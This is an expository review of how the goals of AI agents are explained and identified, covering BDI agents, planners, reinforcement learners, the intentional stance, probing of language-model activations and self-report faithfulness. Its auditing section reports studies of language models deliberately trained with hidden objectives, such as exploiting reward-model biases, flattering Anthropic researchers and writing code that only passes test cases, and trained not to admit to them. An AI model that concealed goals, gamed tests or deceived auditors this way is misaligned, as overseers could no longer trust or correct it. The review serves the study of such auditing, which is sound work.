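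An explainer can therefore draw on the goals and beliefs that the agent used. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach by Harbers and colleagues that selects these goals and beliefs from a log of the agent's past mental states and actions. An action usually has both a belief and a goal as reasons. For example, a boy might open a window because he believes someone is outside and wants to see who it is.

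Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, sets out a general algorithm, which extends earlier work with colleagues. It uses a goal-plan tree, in which the leaves are actions and every other node is a goal. Some goals require the agent to complete all their branches, while others require only one. In his example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

| Option | Condition | Steps |
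|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (free, poor quality) | A staff card is available | Get its own card or a colleague's, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office (free, decent) | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee |
| Shop (good, expensive) | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

To explain an action, the algorithm collects three types of reason:

1. **Desires.** It takes the goals above the action in the tree. It leaves out any goal that only offers a choice, because "get coffee" is less informative than "get coffee from the kitchen".
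2. **Beliefs.** It takes the conditions on the action and on the goals above it, along with the preconditions of the action and of earlier ones. It leaves out preconditions that an earlier step was bound to achieve, such as being at the shop after walking there. It also includes the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
3. **Preferences.** Where another option was available and the agent didn't take it, the algorithm reports that the agent preferred the option it took. Winikoff calls these preferences "valuings".

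Suppose the agent picks up its own staff card. A colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is not in her office. The full explanation has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, and believed that a staff card was available and that Ann was not in her office. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The algorithm takes a log of the agent's actions as input and uses it to check that the agent did the action being explained. If the agent never picked up its card, the right answer to "why did you pick it up?" is that it didn't. The explainer doesn't use the log to work out the goal, because even before the agent did anything, picking up the card occurred in the tree only as a step towards kitchen coffee.

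This works because the action appears only once in the tree. If a warehouse robot's tree contained "move east" under both A and C, and the log recorded only "move east", the engineer would face the same problem as the visitor. The log would also have to record which goal the robot was pursuing.

Explanations based on the abstract tree could go wrong when a plan called itself or ran more than once. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues address this in *AgentSpeaX* by recording the particular plans the agent carries out, with the time of each step. A cleaning robot can then explain why it picked up rubbish on a particular occasion. It believed there was rubbish where it stood, wanted to take it to the bin, and preferred doing so to exploring further.

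Preferences are a partial exception to the claim that the log is not evidence. Winikoff's basic algorithm infers that the agent preferred kitchen coffee from its choosing it when it could have gone to the shop, since the tree doesn't store preferences. An agent that chose at random could produce the same log, and the explanation would wrongly attribute a preference to it. Winikoff notes that a designer can add information about the value of each option, which would let the explainer state why the agent valued one more.

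### Why this action and not that one

Winikoff's 2026 version also answers contrastive questions ("why X instead of F?") by filtering the full explanation. It removes goals that X and F share. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that X was the first thing to surprise the person asking. It keeps the reasons that apply where the paths to X and F divide, or below that point on the path to X.

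If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of the six reasons are relevant: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The goal of getting kitchen coffee isn't relevant, because the agent could have achieved it with either card. So an explanation of a goal-directed action can be complete for the person asking without naming the goal.

The explanation depends heavily on the choice of alternative. If the question is why the agent took its card instead of going to the shop, the same rules keep all six reasons, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. When nobody specifies an alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for all valid alternatives, so here it also returns the full explanation.

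Winikoff measured the reduction in length on 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes, modelled on a published tree for a BDI agent. He compared the full and contrastive explanations for each action and each valid alternative. A contrastive explanation is a filtered version of the full one, so it can't be longer. Its median length stayed roughly constant once the full explanation had more than 10 parts, so the reduction grew with the length of the full explanation.

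He then asked people to judge a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations, and one received none. Of 161 responses, he analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. The median trust scores, out of 5, were:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
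|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Full | 3.00 | 3.17 |

Scores for contrastive and full explanations differed significantly for both systems (p = 0.009 and 0.042), but neither type differed significantly from no explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, Winikoff gives the medians for full explanations as 3.17 and 3, apparently by swapping the two systems, but they are still the lowest scores.

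The other measures were less consistent. When people compared the explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. Their ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given the number of tests. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none.

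Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust and that a contrastive explanation can fail if it addresses the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation contrasted this with tossing it in the air. The filter therefore removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

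A survey by Wang and colleagues makes a related point about goals. They described a kitchen robot to 33 people at academic institutions and gave examples of it acting unexpectedly. For instance, someone asks it to load used cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to open the dishwasher without picking up the cups. People rated six types of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful):

| What the explanation contains | Average usefulness |
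|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

A goal recogniser returns only the high-level goal, which was almost useless as an explanation here, partly because each scenario had already told people what the household task was. A visitor who did not know what the robot was for might rate the same answer much higher.

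People were also more likely to want an explanation when the robot surprised them. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore have the robot keep a set of expected next actions for every action it takes. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and then adds it to the set. Observation has a role here because the user's experience of the robot determines when an explanation is worth giving.

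### Why the agent has the goal

An explanation of an action normally takes the agent's goal as given, but one can also ask why the agent adopted that goal or set another aside. *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski, 2020) explains these choices using formal argumentation, which represents reasons as arguments that can attack one another.

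*Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) describes an agent that selects goals in four stages instead of the usual two. A goal becomes active when one of the agent's beliefs motivates it, and pursuable once the agent has assessed it. The agent then chooses among pursuable goals based on their costs, their conflicts and its own preferences. Finally, it checks that it has the means to achieve a chosen goal before making the goal executive, meaning ready to act on. An explanation identifies the beliefs that account for a goal having one status rather than another.

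Jasinski (2022), in *Geração de Explicações Contrastivas para Seleção de Objetivos em Agentes BDI*, a dissertation, also compares different goals and different times. The examples come from a simulated cleaning robot:

- Why is the goal of mopping one cell active and not executive?
- Why is sweeping one cell executive, when mopping another is only active?
- Why was replacing the mop not executive at time 2, when it was at time 6?

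The method builds explanations from a history of the agent's reasoning. For each cycle, the history lists the goals that changed status and the beliefs the agent added or removed. The history contains no actions, so the method can explain a goal the agent has not begun to pursue. The method returns a set of possible explanations, and Jasinski leaves how to choose among them and present the chosen one to later work. The method assumes that the agent is honest and doesn't withhold information, except to keep an explanation simple.

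Observation can't easily replace such a history. Suppose the warehouse robot has orders for B and C, sets B aside because it believes bay B is closed, and drives to C. A visitor could correctly infer that its goal is C, but would see the same route if the robot had never received an order for B.

### Explaining a plan before anyone carries it out

A planner also has its goal from the start, and it can explain a plan before anyone begins to carry it out. The simplest explanation gives an action's role in the plan. An early action may make a fact true that a later action needs, and following these links leads to the goal. This kind of explanation is correct but tedious on the grid, where the first move east makes at(1,0) true, which the second move requires, and so on through all eight moves to C.

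Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) propose a shorter form of explanation in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*: the action and the subgoal it serves. In a car factory, fastening bolts could be a step towards building the chassis or the drivetrain. "Fasten the bolts for the chassis" identifies the subgoal before the work starts, whereas an observer might have to wait for further actions to infer it.

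The paper tested this in an experiment with 105 people working on a restaurant planning task. A system recommended actions, some of them poor. Some people received only the recommendation, some also received a chain of links to later actions, and some received the subgoal. Those who received the subgoal did the task better, rejected more of the poor recommendations, and performed more reliably after the system stopped giving advice. The experiment shows that explaining an action differs from justifying it, because an explainer can correctly identify the subgoal an action serves even when the action is a poor way to achieve it.

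A planner can answer "why not another plan?" by trying the alternative. Sado and colleagues describe XAI-Plan, a system that lets a user suggest a different action, makes a new plan around it, and compares the two plans. On the grid, the engineer might ask why the robot's plan for C starts east instead of north. A plan that starts north also takes 8 moves, so length doesn't explain the choice. Reporting that tie is better than inventing a preference, and it shows that even complete access to a planner doesn't guarantee a reason for every action.

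### Goals that conflict

A planner may have several goals and not enough time or fuel for all of them. Čyras and colleagues describe a method by Eifler and colleagues that explains which goals are incompatible. It finds minimal unsolvable sets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together but that become achievable if any one goal is removed.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to visit A, B and C, but has only enough charge for 8 moves. The planner can work out the cost of each combination:

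| Goals | Moves needed | Possible with 8 moves? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8 | Yes |
| B and C | 8 | Yes |
| A and B | 12 | No |
| A, B and C | 12 | No |

The only minimal unsolvable set is {A, B}. The set of all three goals is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal because it stays unsolvable when C is removed. If the robot plans to visit A and C, the answer to "why not B as well?" is that it would have to give up A. The engineer can learn this before the robot moves. The visitor might see it go to A and then C, but he couldn't tell from those moves alone that B was also on its list, or that it left B out because of the battery.

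### Goals that no plan can reach

Sometimes no plan exists, so there is no sequence of actions to explain. Programs can produce formal proofs that a problem has no solution, but these proofs are meant for other programs to check and may mean little to a person. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues instead look for a necessary step that the agent can't complete.

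In one example, a user asks for one taxi to pick up four people, and the booking system refuses. In any plan that uses only one taxi, the taxi must at some point carry three passengers, but new city rules allow only two. The system can point to that step and mention the new rule.

Finding the step is harder than it sounds. The planner normally looks for necessary steps by considering the plans for a goal, and here there are none. Sreedharan and colleagues get around this in three stages:

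1. The program considers simplified versions of the problem that leave out some facts. It looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the goal unreachable when it puts them back.
2. It finds the landmarks for the goal in a simplified version where the goal is still reachable. Any real plan would have to achieve them too, because leaving out facts never makes the problem harder.
3. It checks the landmarks in order, in the version where the goal is unreachable, and reports the first that the agent can't achieve.

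Suppose pallets block (3,4) and (4,3), the only two cells next to C. If the program ignores the pallets, it can find plans for C, and every plan passes through (3,4) or (4,3), so "the robot is at (3,4) or (4,3)" is a landmark. When the program puts the pallets back, the robot can't achieve this landmark. The explanation is that the robot must pass through one of these cells to reach C, and pallets block both.

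Pereira and colleagues used landmarks to recognise a goal from an actor's progress. Here the program uses landmarks to explain a lack of progress towards a goal it already has. A recogniser that required a plan for each candidate goal would have ruled out C, even if C was the robot's actual goal.

The engineer may also want to know how to make the goal reachable. Čyras and colleagues describe "excuses", minimal changes to the initial state that would do this. Moving either pallet would be enough, so there are two excuses. A user whose map doesn't show the pallets may instead need what researchers call model reconciliation. The program compares its domain model with the user's and suggests the few corrections that would lead the user to the same conclusion. An explanation that uses no observations of the actor may still need information about the person who receives it.

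### When a stored goal does not drive behaviour

All these explanations assume that the stored goal helps determine what the agent does. A sceptic could say the engineer has only found a label, like the variable named "destination" that had no effect on where the robot drove.

When the arrival of a goal triggers a plan in a BDI agent, that goal is one of the causes of the plan's actions, whatever the goal is called. But in AgentSpeak, the language that Winikoff and colleagues use, a change in the agent's beliefs can also trigger a plan, so some actions have no such goal as a cause. If a robot's program makes it stop whenever it believes a person is nearby, that belief explains why it stopped. "It stopped because it was going to C" would be false even if C was its stored goal.

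Many robots also combine deliberate planning with quick reactions. Sado and colleagues call these hybrid agents. The planning part uses a model of the world to work towards a goal, while the reactive part responds directly to events. If the warehouse robot swerves because its reactive part has detected an obstacle, an explainer with access only to the planner may still connect the swerve to C. The log therefore needs to record which part of the program produced each action.

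Some explainers have no reliable connection to the agent's reasons. Sado and colleagues describe a system by Ehsan and colleagues for an agent that plays the video game Frogger. Ehsan's team recorded people talking through their own play, then trained a network to produce similar remarks about the agent's moves. The network generates reasons a person might have given for the same move, but these may not match how the agent chose it, so an explanation can mention a goal that no one has found in the agent.

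The engineer can test her claim by changing only the stored goal, from C to A, and running the program in a simulator. If the simulated robot goes to A, the stored goal affects where it drives. If it still goes to C, her explanation was wrong, even if the program clearly displayed the goal. In a short program, she may be able to trace how the code uses the goal without running it.

Running the simulation means observing behaviour, so the sceptic is right that observations can help to check an explanation. But the visitor uses the robot's moves to choose among A, B and C, while the engineer uses a simulated run to check whether changing a known goal changes the route. Her test also requires a goal that she can find and edit, which a trained network may not have.

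## Finding the goals of trained agents

Suppose the warehouse replaces the robot's program with a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The engineer chose the reward for its training, perhaps 10 points for reaching C and a penalty of 1 for each move. But the reward was part of the training program, and the finished network contains only numerical weights, none labelled as a goal. If C was always the brightest corner of the warehouse during training, the network may have learned to drive towards light rather than towards C.

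The engineer can watch the robot, as the visitor does. She can also read its training records, run its network in situations the visitor never sees, and examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the network is a language model, she can ask it for its reasons.

### What the agent expected during training

Many trial-and-error learners store action values Q(s, a), like those in inverse planning, as estimates of the total reward that will follow. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that these values do not, in general, reveal which outcome the agent expects. Their proof uses a small example:

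| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₀ | s₁ | 0 |
| s₀ | a₁ | s₂ | 0 |
| s₁ | a₀ | end | 2 |
| s₁ | a₁ | end | 1 |
| s₂ | a₀ | end | 1 |
| s₂ | a₁ | end | 2 |

Both actions in s₀ have a value of 2, because each leads to a state where the best available reward is 2. Someone who knows only that s₀ is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent expects to go through s₁ or s₂. Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to every problem with more than one optimal policy.

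Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information while the agent is learning. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates a value each time it moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest value in s′, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Alongside each value, Yau and colleagues keep a "belief map" H(s, a), a table of how often the agent expects to visit each pair of a state and an action from then on. Its update has the same form:

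H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

where 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the pair (s, a) and 0 everywhere else. The only change is that a count of visits replaces the reward. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward R for that pair, and adding up the results, therefore gives back the value:

Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b) = Q(s, a)

The sum covers every state x and action b. According to Theorem 2, this equation holds after every update if all values and belief maps start at zero.

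In the example with γ = 1, after training, H(s₀, a₀) has a 1 for both (s₀, a₀) and (s₁, a₀), while H(s₀, a₁) has a 1 for both (s₀, a₁) and (s₂, a₁). Both give a value of 2, but through different routes. The equation also holds during training. With α = 1/2, the first time the agent takes a₀ in s₁, the value rises from 0 to 1 and the expected number of visits rises from 0 to 1/2, which multiplied by the reward of 2 gives 1.

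Yau and colleagues conclude that no method could produce such explanations after training. That seems too strong if the engineer has the domain model as well as the values. She could simulate the agent by choosing the highest-valued action in each state, and see where it goes. In the example, she would learn that a₀ leads through s₁ to a reward of 2, and only the tie in s₀ would remain.

But a simulation shows what the agent would do now, which can differ from what it learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player well and another on a small, fixed set of past experience. The second player stopped taking cards too early. A simulation with the real odds would not have explained why, but the player's belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card.

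A belief map shows every place the agent expects to pass through, so it doesn't by itself identify the agent's goal. In a test with a simulated taxi, the map first showed several overlapping routes, including the trip to the passenger and the trip back, and it narrowed to one path as the taxi approached its destination. The engineer needs the rewards, which she already has, to separate the destination from the places on the way.

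The method also needs a lot of memory. The small warehouse grid has 80 possible moves, so the robot would store 80 values and 80 × 80 = 6,400 expected visits. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a second network to approximate the belief map. The guarantee no longer holds because networks start from random weights, and Yau and colleagues warn that the result could attribute the wrong intention to the agent.

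### Knowing the whole policy

After seeing four moves east, the visitor can't tell whether the robot is heading for A or C. The engineer can put a copy of the network at (4,0) in a simulator and see whether it stops or turns north. If she could do this for every possible situation, she would know the robot's whole policy and would learn nothing more by watching it.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how probable each of a system's actions would be after any sequence of inputs and earlier actions. They ask what goals and beliefs this theorist could attribute to the system. The "intentional stance" is Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

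The theorist then looks for an imaginary environment in which that behaviour would be ideal. McGregor and colleagues call it a teleo-environment. It takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If no other policy would do better, the theorist may say, whatever the system's real environment, that the system acts as if it believed it was in the imaginary one and wanted this kind of success.

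A robot that drives to (4,4) from every cell would fit all of these descriptions:

- It has an accurate map and wants to reach C.
- It wants to reach A and wrongly believes that A is at (4,4).
- It believes that it will succeed whatever it does.
- It believes that it must make exactly the moves it does make, and that any other move would rule out success for good.

The third description fits any system, because every policy is ideal if success is certain. The fourth fits any deterministic system and makes its behaviour the only ideal policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy with random choices can't be the only ideal one, because it mixes deterministic policies that would each have to be ideal too.

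The whole policy therefore doesn't determine the robot's goal, just as it didn't in inverse reinforcement learning. The ambiguity is greater here because inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as known. McGregor and colleagues consider the range of possible descriptions a strength, because they think an observer chooses whether and how to take the intentional stance. They admit that their framework can't yet identify which description is most natural or useful. Most people would choose the first description for the robot, but they would be relying on knowledge beyond its policy, such as what warehouse robots are for.

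The framework also has a surprising consequence for how attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a system's first action succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X. If the action fails, the system ends up in room Y, which looks the same. In X, pressing a red button would bring a second success. In Y, pressing a blue button would bring a first one. The system needs only one success, which it already has if it is in X, so it should always press blue in case it is in Y.

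A theorist who updated the system's beliefs by Bayes' rule would say that it was 90% sure of being in X, and would expect it to press red. To match the system's actual behaviour, he must also assume that it has not succeeded yet, which puts it in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". The belief he attributes to the system depends partly on the goal he attributes to it, so he can't establish the two separately.

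The weights of a large network determine its policy, but nobody has the whole policy in a usable form. A language model, for example, can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to try them all, so researchers have to sample its behaviour or examine its internals.

### Looking for a goal in a network's activations

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did both with GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid, told it to reach the goal square, and let it reason before each move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the model made 10 attempts on each of 10 grids.

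The model mostly behaved as one would expect of an agent trying to reach the square. It chose worse moves on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players make progress in games. An observer who saw only those moves might have concluded that the key was the goal.

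Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal inside the model by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations, to predict whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Before the model reasoned about its move, the best probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly. It identified most goal cells but also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. Its best estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two cells on average, even on the largest grids.

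These decoded maps offer a way to tell whether a bad move came from a wrong map or from a lack of interest in the goal. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
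| 11 by 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 15 by 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |
| Mazes of all sizes | 67% | 66% | 37% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of its failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. This is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same moves would be optimal on an unrelated map. On an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal is in a different row and column from the agent, so a mistake on the real grid can easily be optimal on a slightly different map. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded maps did.

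Other probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves together. The best of these got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterward. Meanwhile, accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the grid to choosing an action. Longer plans were harder to decode, and the probe got all of the next five moves right in at most 7% of cases. That is well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but random guessing is easy to beat because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move.

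A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. So Arghal and colleagues tried a version of the engineer's test from the previous section, in which she changed the robot's stored goal and watched where it went. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the map or just before it gives its move. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect, even though the probes could decode the goal there.

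Arghal and colleagues also knew the goal in advance because they had written it in the prompt, so they could label the goal square when they trained the probe. They did not label keys, which meant the probe could not have shown whether the model represented the key as something worth reaching. A probe can detect only the kinds of things its designer chose to label, much as a goal recogniser with a fixed list of candidates can identify only the goals on that list.

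### Searching for an objective that someone planted

Auditing is harder when the auditor doesn't know the goal in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested this with an "auditing game". According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model using its behaviour, internals and training data.

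Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that didn't had no access to the training data. This suggests that the training data was the most useful source, which makes sense because the planted objective came from it. But four teams and one model are not enough to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble goals, such as making the user emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that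 described it. All of them then had further training to stop them admitting to the behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues added one more tool at a time. It finished with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
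| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations that are meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools all use only the model's output. Each relied on a second model to write a varied set of prompts, and without those prompts it was no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examined or changed the model's internals raised success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

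The training data helped here too, although the investigator never saw it. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and examining the model's internals didn't help. But when it asked the model to write the user's next message, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in its training examples. The investigator then knew what to test, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

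Sheshadri and colleagues found that evidence was easier to uncover than to interpret. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features detected "competitive programming", but the investigating model then asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. A better investigator might have made the connection, so the low scores for internal tools may partly reflect the investigator's weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted behaviours may also be easier to find than goals that develop gradually over a training run.

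### Asking the model for its reasons

A BDI agent explains a decision by looking up a stored goal. A language model can also explain its own decisions, and its explanations may look similar, but it generates them in the same way as any other text. No step in that process requires it to consult whatever produced the decision.

Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind a model's output, and says that measuring it is an open problem because nobody can observe that reasoning directly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit a model's explanations of itself. One reason is that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking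 for an explanation may also change the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use prediction as a test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with explanations. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

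(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions improve from 70% to 80% correct, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle could not have been its whole reason.

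Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better for prediction, raising average scores by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the replacements, depending on the model family. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the effect, though consistent, is small. In the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, scores were 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Nearly nine tenths of the benefit could therefore be had from another model given only the question and the answer. Most of what these explanations convey could be a good guess at why someone would give that answer.

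One way to test whether a model can report its goals rather than guess them is to give it preferences that nobody could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between apartments according to random weights for features such as ceiling height and natural light. The training data did not include the weights. The models' reports of how heavily they weighed each feature correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. For models without this training, the correlation was close to zero. Training the models to report the correct weights for some of the people raised the correlations for the others to about 0.75.

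The models had therefore learned something about their own preferences that they could describe. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether this was introspection, because a model might learn to make certain choices and separately learn to give a matching description of itself.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and tested it at different points in its training. These are the correlations at two of those points:

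| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the preferences behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model already acted on its new preferences but could barely report them. This is strong evidence that a self-report is not a read-out of a stored goal, because a read-out would have been accurate as soon as the preferences began to guide the model's choices. Two smaller models of 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of their real preferences.

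Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce descriptions could use them. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate. They then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of components were more alike in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08, where 1 means identical.

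If this holds more widely, an auditor could judge whether to trust a model's account of its goals without already knowing them. The evidence is limited, because all the accurate reporters started from the later version of one model and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version. The measure might be detecting some other difference between the versions. The goals were also simple numerical preferences that researchers had trained into the model, which are much easier to define and check than a goal nobody intended.

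## Deriving instrumental goals from final goals

An engineer who knows a robot's objective can often work out some of its intermediate steps before it moves. If the robot is going to C and the only way in is through a doorway, it must go through that doorway. Reaching C is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Getting to the doorway is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because doing so helps achieve another goal. Programmers write such steps into a BDI agent's goal tree in advance, while other methods derive them from an objective and a model of the situation.

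Methods that derive instrumental goals from final goals need a way to tell a means from a side effect. For example, a robot on its way to location C also runs down its battery and blocks an aisle for a few seconds. An accurate model predicts both effects, but neither is a goal.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent intends an outcome by whether it would still have a reason to act if it could have the outcome anyway. In the paper's simplest definition, an agent that takes action a intends an outcome o if another action a′ would have served it equally well had a′ also been certain to bring about o.

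In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and he cares about nothing else:

| What is guaranteed | Value of starting the fire | Value of not starting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| The insurer pays | 10 | 10 |

Bob would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but he would have no reason to start it if the insurer were certain to pay. He therefore intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car. Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and also covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow.

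The formal version uses a causal influence model, a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. It has three kinds of variable. The agent sets the decision variable, the world determines the chance variables, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of the utility variables. In Bob's diagram, arrows lead from his decision to the payment and to the car, and from the payment to his utility.

The full model also contains a function for each chance and utility variable that computes its value from the variables that point to it. Background variables outside the diagram supply the randomness. Ward and colleagues call an assignment of values to these background variables a setting. A setting and a policy together determine everything that happens in the model.

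Suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed any policy in a reference set. Under the full definition, it intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O. For each variable in Y there is a set of settings, and for those in O this set includes e.
2. For some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed]. Here E[U] is expected total utility, and "fixed" means that in its chosen settings each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π.
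3. No smaller choice of variables or settings also satisfies the inequality.

The third condition excludes side effects. Fixing both the payment and the car would satisfy the inequality for Bob, but fixing the payment alone is enough, so the condition excludes the car.

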